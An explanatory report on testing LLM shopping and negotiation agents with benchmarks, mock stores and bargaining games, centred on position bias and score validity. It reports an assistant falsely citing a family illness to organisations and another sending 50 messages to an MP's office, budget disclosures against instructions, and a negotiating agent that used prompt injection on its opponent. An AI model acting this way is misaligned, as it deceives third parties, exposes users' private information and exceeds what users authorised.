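# Judging LLM agents by simulated marketplaces and shopping benchmarks before relying on them

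## What these tests are and what they are asked to show

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to carry out a goal in steps. It may search the web, send a message or make a payment. People and companies now use such agents to buy and sell goods and to advise on what to buy. Developers and researchers often try the agents first in artificial settings, such as made-up shops, haggling sessions between two models, or whole markets simulated in software. The results then inform decisions about real money. How far people can rely on these results depends on the kind of test and on the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision.

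By late 2026, two large companies had released buying agents to ordinary consumers. OpenAI calls its agents Dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a dot is always on, has its own computer, and works towards goals and within limits set by its user. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Between those dates, it introduced a wallet, at first only for the more expensive US subscriptions, that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check at every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user sees the items and the total before approving, although the aim is to give agents more control eventually, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet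 to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Approving each purchase protects the user against a wrong total but does little about a better or cheaper product that the agent never showed.

*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes Meta's rival, Muse, as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. More than ten million people in the US and Canada set one up in the first six weeks, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, according to figures from Meta's chief executive that Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives outsiders a reason to check whose interests its recommendations serve. On the selling side, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* lists Shopify Sidekick, Salesforce Einstein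 and Meta's Business AI among the assistants that already help merchants run their shops and deal with customers.

### Five kinds of test

A shopping benchmark is a fixed set of buying or customer-service tasks with a rule for scoring success. OpenAI's *LifeVal* includes such tasks in the form of grocery orders, alongside others in childcare, personal finances and government paperwork. It has 169 tasks in all, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). OpenAI averages the results of several attempts at each task, then averages across tasks with equal weight. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 per cent and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6 per cent. OpenAI has tracked its models' progress with LifeVal for a year and has used it to decide what to improve. When it opened Dots to cheaper subscriptions, it also cited LifeVal as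 evidence that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

A mock store is an artificial shop page whose listings, prices and layout the experimenter controls. The experimenter watches what the agent picks, and there may be no right answer to score. Suppose an agent visits a page of eight kettles several hundred times. One kettle is at the top in half the visits and at the bottom in the other half, and nothing else differs. If the agent picks that kettle less often when it is at the bottom, the drop is a position effect, which is a change in a product's chance of being chosen that comes only from its place on the page.

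Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, built a bargaining game around hotel rooms. Language models play both the guest and the seller. Each guest has a spending limit, a fallback option, and private values for features such as breakfast, a quiet room and a late checkout. The seller asks questions over two rounds and then makes an offer. Because the experimenters set the private values, they can calculate exactly how good the deal was for each side, which nobody can do for a real hotel guest.

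The remaining two kinds are larger. A simulated marketplace is a software environment in which agents search, negotiate and trade with no real goods or money. One example is Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which has 100 customers and 300 businesses. In a simulated business, one agent runs a firm for a long stretch of simulated time. In Vending-Bench, for example, the agent runs a vending-machine operation.

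Which test is worth running depends on which failure the user is worried about. A benchmark is enough if the concern is wrong orders. A company whose agent will haggle needs a test in which the other party also haggles. Crowd effects, such as every seller rushing to reply first, can appear only in a test with many participants. An agent that does well in its first week and badly in its tenth will look fine in any test that stops after the first week.

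### The agent as product and the model as customer

Most of the examples so far test an agent that somebody means to deploy. The same software can also be used to study human customers, with a model standing in for them. A retailer who wants to know how shoppers would react to a price rise might use a few thousand runs of a language model instead of recruiting shoppers. (A run is one complete attempt at a task or simulation. Runs can differ because model output is partly random.) Zhu and Chang cite earlier proposals in economics to use language models as simulated economic agents, with preferences and endowments that the researcher assigns.

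Evidence that an agent shops well is not evidence that it shops like a person. Suppose that in the kettle store the agent finds the cheapest kettle that meets the request in every run, wherever it is listed. That is good news for a company about to release the agent, but a shop owner who wants to forecast sales learns almost nothing from it, because people also buy kettles by brand, by colour and out of habit, and many never scroll to the bottom of the page. A model that shared people's bias toward the top listing would be a better stand-in for them, but few people would want it to do their shopping.

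One test can raise questions about both a product and the people it contacts. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had passed. The assistants could look things up on the real web and read email, but Vals AI intercepted everything they sent, and simulated recipients wrote the replies. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of the local member of parliament. This is direct evidence about the product. But the simulated replies can't show whether a real parliamentary office would have blocked the sender after the third email, unless somebody has compared them with real ones. The simulation also limits the evidence about the product, because what an assistant does next depends on the replies it has received. Grok 4.7 might have sent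 20 messages or 400 if the recipients had been more lifelike.

Some customer-service benchmarks use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. An agent can likewise fail such a test because it handled the customer badly, or because the simulated customer was confused in a way that real customers are not.

### Why anyone simulates

The simplest reason to test agents in simulation is that their mistakes don't reach real people. In the Vals AI experiment, another of the assistants, Fable 5.1, told five organisations about a private illness in the user's family and falsely gave it as the cause of the late claim. In real use, that would have been a breach of privacy and a lie told in the user's name.

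Simulation also lets an experimenter repeat a situation and change one thing in it. Zhu and Chang sent the same 30 simulated guests to every model and under every version of the platform's rules. In the controlled version of their study, only two settings differed: whether the platform blocked questions about secrets such as the guest's budget, and whether it forced the seller to make extras optional. A real platform could get strong evidence by randomly assigning guests to different rules and comparing the groups, but it could not have the same guest bargain again for the same room with no memory of the first attempt. It would also have to guess what the room was worth to each guest.

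The third reason is that markets in which agents act on both sides hardly exist yet. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal with a business's agent, and that Meta's finance chief expects adoption to be uneven. Steele notes that some retailers ban AI agents from their sites. Microsoft argues that real deployments raise questions about manipulation, fairness and bias that nobody can safely answer in a live system, and that tests with only one or two agents miss what happens when many trade at once.

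The absence of a real two-sided agent market is a good reason to run simulations, but it also means there is nothing yet to check them against, so it gives little reason to believe their results. A test that has held up against real comparisons, with human shoppers or actual trades, deserves much more trust than one that nobody has compared with anything.

### From a score to a decision

A household, or a platform acting for many households, might learn that an agent scored 80 per cent on a shopping benchmark and consider letting it order groceries unattended. Basing that decision on the score requires accepting three inferences: that the score reflects what the agent did, that what the agent did is the behaviour the test is meant to measure, and that this behaviour will carry over to real use.

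A benchmark score can misrepresent what an agent did. A scoring rule that checks only the final basket will give full marks to an agent that looked up the answers online. An average can also hide how consistent an agent is. If each attempt is scored as a pass or fail, an agent that averages 80 per cent may complete four fifths of its tasks every time and the rest never, in which case its owner soon learns which tasks not to give it. Or it may complete every task four times out of five. If its errors are independent, a household that relies on this second kind of agent for a weekly order will get five correct orders in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and won't be able to predict which weeks will go wrong.

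The two agents differ in reliability, which is how consistently an agent does the right thing over repeated runs and changed conditions. An average score does not measure this. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that ranking agents by a single total leaves out much of what matters in deployment, and that no one benchmark covers more than four or five of the relevant dimensions. Lowering the randomness of the model's output does not eliminate variation between runs. Zhu and Chang used a low setting, but when they reran the four guests with the most extreme results, about half of the variation in outcomes came from rerunning the same dialogue. Because of how those four were chosen, the fraction will not hold generally, but it is a reason to be cautious about any table built from single runs.

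Whether an agent's actions show the behaviour a test names is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a construct is a quantity, such as a personality trait, that cannot be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs too. In a simulated market, the question also applies to the other participants. Zhu and Chang point out that calling a model a self-interested seller does not establish that it maximises profit. If the "greedy" seller actually responds agreeably instead of seeking profit, there is no greed for a rule to protect buyers from, and any benefit the experimenter measures must come from something else.

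Benchmark designers are often careless. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found vague definitions of what was being tested, insufficient sampling and missing reliability checks. Agreement between benchmarks is less reassuring than it looks, because strong models tend to do well at everything. A bargaining test that ranks models in the same order as an algebra test may be measuring general ability rather than bargaining skill.

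Outcomes need to be defined as carefully as behaviours, especially surplus, profit and welfare. Suppose a hotel room with breakfast is worth £200 to a guest and costs the hotel £110 to provide. At a price of £150, the guest gains £50, which is the buyer's surplus, and the hotel gains £40, which is the seller's profit. Welfare is the sum, £90. If the hotel's agent finds out the guest's budget and charges £190, the surplus falls to £10 and the profit rises to £80, but welfare is still £90 because the higher price only moves money from the guest to the hotel. Welfare changes if the deal collapses or its contents change. If the hotel insists on including a sea view that costs it £20 and is worth £5 to the guest, welfare falls by £15 whatever the price. Zhu and Chang also subtract whatever the guest could have gained elsewhere, so that they count only what the trade adds. Microsoft's measure,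 "consumer welfare", adds up only the buyers' gains, so a rise in it may be a transfer from sellers.

A test result has external validity if it also holds in real use. An agent that ignored the order of eight tidy listings might be influenced by it on a real site with adverts and pop-ups. The agent might also have recognised the mock store as a test and behaved differently there.

Predictive validity is a stricter standard, which requires test results to forecast measured outcomes in real use. Agents' ranking on a benchmark should roughly match their ranking by wrong deliveries, returns and money overspent. A test can have some external validity and still fail this standard. For instance, every agent that favours top listings in a mock store might also favour them on real sites, but the size of the bias in the test might not predict its size in use. *Gold vs. Translation* summarises work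 which found that high scores on benchmarks made from medical examinations did not predict how well models handled real clinical records.

Papers use these terms differently. *Measuring what Matters* treats predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, but an auditor does better to separate them because the remedies differ. A simulation whose sellers don't seek profit has to be rebuilt, while fixing a score that predicts nothing requires data from real use. Patel and colleagues define predictive validity more narrowly, as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks used to evaluate it and its rank on tasks held back. That check is easy to run and catches agents tuned to a particular set of tasks. But the tasks held back may also be simulated, so an agent could keep its rank on them without anyone having recorded a real purchase.

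## Testing how an agent chooses in a mock store

In the mock store with the eight kettles, only the position of one product changed. If an experimenter also randomises prices, ratings and tags, a single experiment can measure how much weight an agent gives to each. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues ran such experiments in ACES, a mock store from 2025.

ACES covers eight product categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each category, the store shows eight products from Amazon in a grid of two rows and four columns. The agent opens the store in a browser, searches for the product, takes a screenshot of the results and picks one item. Its instructions are generic because the researchers wanted to see what it does when the user has expressed no preferences.

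For the main experiment, the software made 500 versions of the page in each category. For each version, it put the eight products in a random order and changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. It also randomly added "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" tags (an endorsement by the platform) and low-stock warnings. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then shopped on these pages.

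On a live site, products that sell well tend to move up the page, so the top slots would show high sales even if buyers didn't care about position. ACES randomly assigns products to slots, so if products sell better from the top row over thousands of pages, their position is the cause.

### Turning choices into weights

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how someone picks one option from a set. It assigns every product a score, called its utility. For product j on page i, the utility is

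Uᵢⱼ = β_row·topᵢⱼ + β_col·columnᵢⱼ + β_tag·tagsᵢⱼ + β_price·ln(priceᵢⱼ) + β_rev·ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + β_rat·ratingᵢⱼ + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The term topᵢⱼ is 1 if the product is in the top row and 0 if it is in the bottom row. Columns 1, 2 and 3 each have their own weight, while column 4 is the baseline, with a weight of zero. Each of the three tags has its own weight, which counts only when the tag is present. Price and number of reviews enter as natural logarithms, so a rise from $10 to $11 counts as much as one from $100 to $110. The product's fixed appeal, θⱼ, covers whatever stays the same from page to page, such as its brand and picture. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is random and stands for everything the other terms leave out.

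If the random terms are independent of one another and follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, the probability that the agent picks product j is

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / [exp(Vᵢ₁) + exp(Vᵢ₂) + … + exp(Vᵢ₈)]

where V is the utility without its random term.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the published weights are 1.224 for the top row and −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416 for columns 1 to 3. Suppose the eight products are identical except for position, so the other terms cancel. Being in the top row multiplies a product's exponential by exp(1.224) ≈ 3.40, and the four columns multiply it by 0.74, 1.75, 1.52 and 1. The eight values sum to (3.40 + 1) × (0.74 + 1.75 + 1.52 + 1) ≈ 22.0. The product in the second column of the top row has a value of 3.40 × 1.75 ≈ 5.9, so the agent picks it 27 per cent of the time. The product in the first column of the bottom row has a value of 0.74, so the agent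 picks it about 3 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored position would pick each of them 12.5 per cent of the time.

The same calculation with the published weights for all three models gives the following chances, in per cent:

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5 | 37.4 | 13.1 |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
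| Top row, column 4 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 14.3 |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 12.1 |
| Whole top row | 77.3 | 74.0 | 58.5 |

All three models tend to choose products in the top row, but the best position within it differs by model. A product in the top left corner would do very well with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than chance with Claude Sonnet 4. The position Claude chooses most often is one of those Gemini chooses least often.

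The weights also give the value of a product's position in terms of price. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to its utility, and the weight on the logarithm of price is −1.623. The seller could therefore multiply the price by exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1 before the increase cancelled the gain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offsets a price rise of only 17 per cent. An Overall Pick tag raises a 10 per cent chance of selection to 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 per cent with Gemini, while a Sponsored tag lowers it to 9 and 8 per cent respectively.

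A fitted curve is limited evidence for an effect as large as a doubling of the price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured such trade-offs more directly. The researchers showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of the two, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent, to find the point at which a model chose it only half the time. An experimenter who recorded only how often models chose the product at equal prices would miss large differences between the added sentences. Six of them each won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the price rises that offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

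Buecheler and colleagues also found that the models chose the first option too often. This did not favour either product, because each came first equally often, but such balancing can also hide the bias. An agent that always takes the first option will pick each product half the time, just like an agent that has compared them and has no preference. The experimenter therefore has to shuffle the order and also analyse how it affects the choices.

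### Pages with one right answer

In the main ACES experiment, no choice is plainly wrong, since one shopper may want the cheapest stapler and another the best-rated. ACES also includes pages with one best choice, where all eight listings show the same product but one costs slightly less or has a rating 0.1 higher. An agent choosing at random on these pages would fail 87.5 per cent of the time.

With a discount of 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper item in 63.7 per cent of runs, Sonnet 3.7 in 21 per cent and Sonnet 4 in 0.5 per cent. GPT-4o missed it in 25.8 per cent and its successor GPT-4.1 in 9.3 per cent. Progress on ratings was less steady. GPT-4o missed the better-rated item in 71.7 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 15.1 per cent, but Claude Sonnet got worse between versions 3.7 and 4, from 6.7 to 28.7 per cent. Anyone who had tested version 3.7 and assumed that the next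 version would be at least as good would have been wrong about ratings.

The price result also shows a limit of the conditional logit. The fitted formula predicts that a 1 per cent discount will raise an item's chance of being picked by Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.5 per cent to a little under 13, but the agent picked the discounted item 99.5 per cent of the time. The agent apparently compares listings on a single attribute when nothing else differs, but when they differ in many ways, it weighs price more loosely and position counts for a lot. The fitted weights therefore describe behaviour on mixed pages, and the 27 per cent in the worked example would be a poor forecast for a real page of eight identical kettles. An agent that nearly always picks the cheaper of two identical items can still be strongly influenced by position on the mixed pages that shoppers usually see.

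*Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes a related pattern in a test where models chose between software tools. With two identical listings, a small OpenAI model's share of choices for a tool was 72 percentage points higher when that tool came first. When only one of the tools had a limit large enough for the request, the effect of order vanished. The direction of the bias again depended on the developer. Given two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, and Claude picked it in 21 per cent. (Order in time can matter as well: agents in Microsoft's simulated market favour the first proposal they receive.)

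### Removing the page and changing the instructions

Position effects could come from the way a model reads a screenshot. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a plain list of products in JSON, a text format for exchanging data, instead of a visual page. The effects remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A shop therefore can't assume that serving agents through a data feed removes the problem.

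In the example that Besbes and colleagues show, the first product listed is number 1 and the last is number 8. If the numbers always follow the order of the list, the test can't distinguish a preference for the label "1" from a preference for first place. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) makes this point about pictures of labelled shelves, and its test, ShelfSight, varies labels and positions separately. The distinction matters to a platform because it can renumber products much more easily than it can avoid listing them in some order.

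The researchers also told the agent to ignore position, which made little difference, either on the page or in the list. A stronger instruction, to ignore position and prioritise price, made agents much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick tag, but position still had some effect. Users can thus change what an agent prioritises by stating a preference, but a platform that wants to remove the position effect will probably have to change the design, for instance by shuffling the list before the agent reads it. Shuffling would spread the advantage evenly among sellers over many purchases, but in any single purchase the agent could still pick a worse product because of its position.

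### When information has a cost

ACES puts all the facts the agent needs on one screen. In Tool-Lab, the agent has to request each piece of information separately, so an experimenter can see what it looked up as well as what it bought. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University used Tool-Lab to test eight models.

In one experiment, Wadi and Ma had models choose between coffee products. Finding the lowest price per unit of weight requires both the price and the package size. The goal either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or was worded more vaguely, and each inspection was either free or carried a simulated cost of $10. With the vague goal, the models chose the lowest unit price in 89 per cent of sessions when inspection was free and in 29 per cent when it cost $10. With the specific goal, the figures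 were 94 and 83 per cent. These are averages across models that differed individually.

The record of requests explains much of the drop. Under the vague, costly condition, the models often failed to look up the package weight or the cents in the price, so they lacked a number they needed for an otherwise easy calculation. Splitting dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and models could still leave out the weight. A score based on final choices would have shown only a bad purchase, not whether the developer should improve the agent's calculations or its searching.

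It is less clear that the models made a mistake. Few sensible shoppers would pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee, because the saving would rarely cover the fee. If the user had been paying for each inspection, an agent that kept looking to satisfy the specific goal might have left the user worse off than one that stopped early. Tool-Lab provides good evidence that agents respond to the cost of looking and that vague instructions make them stop sooner. A test would need a more realistic penalty, perhaps a few seconds of delay or a fraction of a cent in computing, to show how much money real users lose this way.

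### How long a result stays valid

The three models in the main ACES experiment are no longer current. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they thought shoppers would find them too slow, and such models may respond to a page differently. The effects were unstable even within one developer's line of models. One update reversed a position effect, and updates could shift sales from some products to others even though the store had not changed.

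Besbes and colleagues have since run ACES on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Like the earlier models, these preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed, avoided sponsored ones and responded to the platform's endorsement. They also showed position effects, which again differed from model to model. So it seems reasonable to expect some position effect in the next model, but not to predict which slot it will favour. All three models are older than GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI has cited in connection with Dots, and no published rerun of ACES appears to cover that generation.

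Later tests still show large differences between models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 per cent of runs, but Claude Opus never did, so the average would badly mislead anyone about to deploy one of the nine. Recently published studies may also use older models. The audit by Buecheler and colleagues appeared in October 2026 and used GPT-4o as its reference model.

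How often a model picks the first of two options can change widely within a day. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which older models chose between two texts, such as product descriptions or film summaries. Across 27 runs, the models took the first text between 11 and 92 per cent of the time. In two runs of the same comparison on a single day, GPT-3.5 took the first text 11 per cent of the time in one and 49 per cent in the other. Because a gap that large can appear without a new release, an experimenter who finds different position effects in two versions of a model should rerun each version before blaming the update.

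Sellers can also make a result obsolete. In another ACES experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to make it more appealing to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. If many sellers did this at once, the gains might cancel out, and evaluators would have to run the test again to learn the new market shares.

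Old estimates can still remain in use after the models they came from have been replaced. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation of markets in which AI agents buy for consumers, uses ACES to set the strength of its agents' position bias. It applies the same 77 to 23 split between the top and bottom halves of the page to Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The published weights imply a similar split for Claude Sonnet 4, but only about 59 to 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who relies on the simulation's results for a newer agent is assuming that the agent shares a bias measured on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

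A published position effect is a reason to test for one, and it makes sense to rerun the test whenever the model, the instructions or the format of the listings changes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a second framework, ABxLab, which can vary prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text. A finding that appears in both frameworks is less likely to come from a quirk of either one.

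### What randomisation can and cannot establish

ACES assigns product positions and tags at random, so its estimates support causal claims about how these affect an agent's choice. Moving a product to the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to buy it, and adding a Sponsored tag made a purchase less likely. Few studies of live shops can isolate such effects as well. These results apply only to the models, instructions and kinds of page in the experiment.

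A tag or a product's position can affect an agent's choice without causing an error. On a real site, an Overall Pick tag may carry information about quality, and an agent that follows it may be serving its user well. ACES assigns the tag at random, so it carries no information there, but the agent has no way to detect this. The experiment measures how strongly the agent relies on the tag, and only data from the platform could show whether the tag is reliable enough to justify this. The same applies to position on a site that lists its best products first.

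A position effect also doesn't show that an agent shops worse than the person it replaces. People favour high-ranked products too, and ACES has no human comparison group. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a song-choice experiment in which most language models had little position bias and humans had more. Choosing songs differs from shopping, but the result counts against assuming that position wouldn't affect a human shopper.

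ACES also leaves out much of shopping. A real agent has to find the right products before it can compare them, and a bad query can exclude the best one from the page. It may also need to open product pages to check a size or a delivery charge. The researchers left these steps out so that a failure to scroll would not be mistaken for a preference. An agent can therefore do well in ACES and still fail at shopping. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents in a Visa study failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television. A mock store also delivers nothing, so it can't show whether a buyer would return a product, such as a lamp that is too large for the desk.

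Real users also have wishes that a generic instruction leaves out. Somebody buying toothpaste may have sensitive teeth, or may want the brand they bought last time. More specific requests would probably reduce the position effect. Order mattered less in *Advertising to Agents* when the listings contained something that settled the choice, and a clear goal kept the Tool-Lab agents looking at the facts they needed. But many people will type only a few words and leave the rest to the agent. To find out which case applies, a company can collect a sample of its customers' requests, with their consent, and use them in the mock store instead of one generic instruction.

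## Testing how agents bargain, and a trial with real goods

A mock store has fixed prices set by the experimenter, but when an agent haggles, the final price depends on both the agent and the other party. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). To test such an agent, an experimenter needs a way to tell a good deal from a bad one.

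### What a bargaining test scores

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early set of bargaining games for language models. In one game, a seller has an object that cost 40 units of an invented currency to make. The buyer has 100 units but values the object at 60. Each side knows only its own figure. The seller makes the first offer, and the two exchange offers for up to ten rounds. If they don't reach an agreement, neither gains anything.

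Any price between 40 and 60, called the bargaining range, leaves both sides better off. At a price of 52, the buyer gains 8 and the seller 12. As in the hotel example, the price only divides the total gain of 20, and a failed deal loses all of it. An agent can also harm its user by agreeing to a price beyond the user's limit.

Testers therefore record whether the agents agree, how they split the gain and whether either broke its limit. An average gain can't replace these separate figures. Suppose three buyer agents each play the game ten times:

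| Buyer agent | Ten attempts | User's gain per attempt | User's gain per deal | Seller's gain per attempt | Deals over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten deals at 52 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| B | Five deals at 44, five failures | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| C | Nine deals at 50, one at 70 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

All three gain their users 8 units per attempt. An experimenter who scores only completed deals will rank B first, although B's user gets nothing half the time and the seller makes almost no profit. C looks the same as A unless the experimenter checks the limit. If the user had only 60 in the bank, the deal at 70 is much worse than the average suggests.

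Sometimes the right result is no deal. If the object had cost the seller 65, there would be no bargaining range and the buyer should reject the deal, so a test that rewarded agreement would reward the wrong result.

### Models against models

Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 games for each ordered pair of four models, all of them now obsolete. Most pairs settled below 50, so buyers did better than sellers. GPT-4 bought at an average of 41, which gave it 95 per cent of the gain. Some of this had little to do with skill, because in a fifth of its games GPT-3.5 apparently mistook its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to get.

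Another of their games shows how a win rate can overstate how well an aggressive agent does. Two players divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. When the researchers told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent, it won 82 per cent of the games that did not end in a tie. That figure leaves out the games in which neither player got any money. Those games became more common, so GPT-4's average payoff was about the same as without the instruction.

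Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, moved closer to ordinary shopping by using real cars, electronic devices and properties at their retail prices. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget was set at one of five levels, from 20 per cent above retail to 20 per cent below wholesale. At the lowest level, no price could both cover the seller's cost and stay within the buyer's budget. Nine models bargained over 50 products for up to 30 rounds, and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

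To measure the effect of using a weak agent, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 bargain against itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with it received 7 to 14 per cent less. These are percentages of the sale price, so a seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. For example, a seller whose goods cost 80 and who gets 93 for them instead of 100 loses 7 per cent of revenue but 35 per cent of profit. The amounts are averages in dollars, with a baseline of $1.42 million, so the most expensive properties must affect the results far more than any phone does.

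The choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but when it was the buyer, its discounts from different sellers differed by up to 14.9 points. In NegotiationArena, sellers all did about equally well while buyers differed, so which role matters more may depend on the rules of the game.

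Better negotiators were not always better at staying within budget. The strongest negotiator overall, o3, went over budget in 2.73 per cent of cases, against 0.36 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. No model exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price. But when given budgets above retail, several disclosed them when the seller asked, despite an instruction to avoid this, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Some weak buyers with low budgets kept pressing for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

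Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets settled early. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a permitted deal. Comparing a budget at retail with one 20 per cent above it avoids this problem, since neither requires a discount.

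Newer models almost always reach agreement, so benchmarks need other measures to tell them apart. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a business for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 concluded sessions with honest suppliers ended without a deal, though this count excludes the 10.9 per cent of sessions that a model opened and never returned to. The share of the bargaining range that an agent kept was more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have earned 50 per cent, so haggling gained Opus 31 points and Kimi 10.

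*TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes cases where no deal would be acceptable to both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never agreed to a deal in those cases, committed no critical violations, and closed 98 to 99 per cent of the deals that were possible. Yet Opus 4.6 earned only 76 per cent of what the benchmark's ideal player earned, and the newer Opus 4.7 earned 73 per cent, a gap larger than the margins of error.

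### Instructions from different people

All these tests give every model much the same instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model the same and varied the instructions. They had 253 people write instructions for a negotiating agent, ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, and matched each against all the others in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair. The others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so the two sides could increase their total gain by trading concessions. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a later version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations, with instructions written by 286 people.

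GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, and in the scenarios with several issues they earned more overall. In completed deals alone, warm agents earned less than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more. This is the difference between A and B in the example above. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

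The study did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones or told their agents to settle sooner, and the analysis adjusts for dominance but not for these differences. To check part of the result against people, the researchers used 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 human participants. The participants' ratings of the experience correlated with those of AI counterparts at 0.54, which leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

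The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the opposing model reveal its position. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent. A company that scored agents only on price would have picked this one, and might then have used it to negotiate with its suppliers.

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, describes another experiment in which people wrote the agents' instructions, this time for the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so $4,000 was at stake. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains. Other participants haggled in person over the same car. Since everyone had the same goal, differences in taste should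 not have affected the results.

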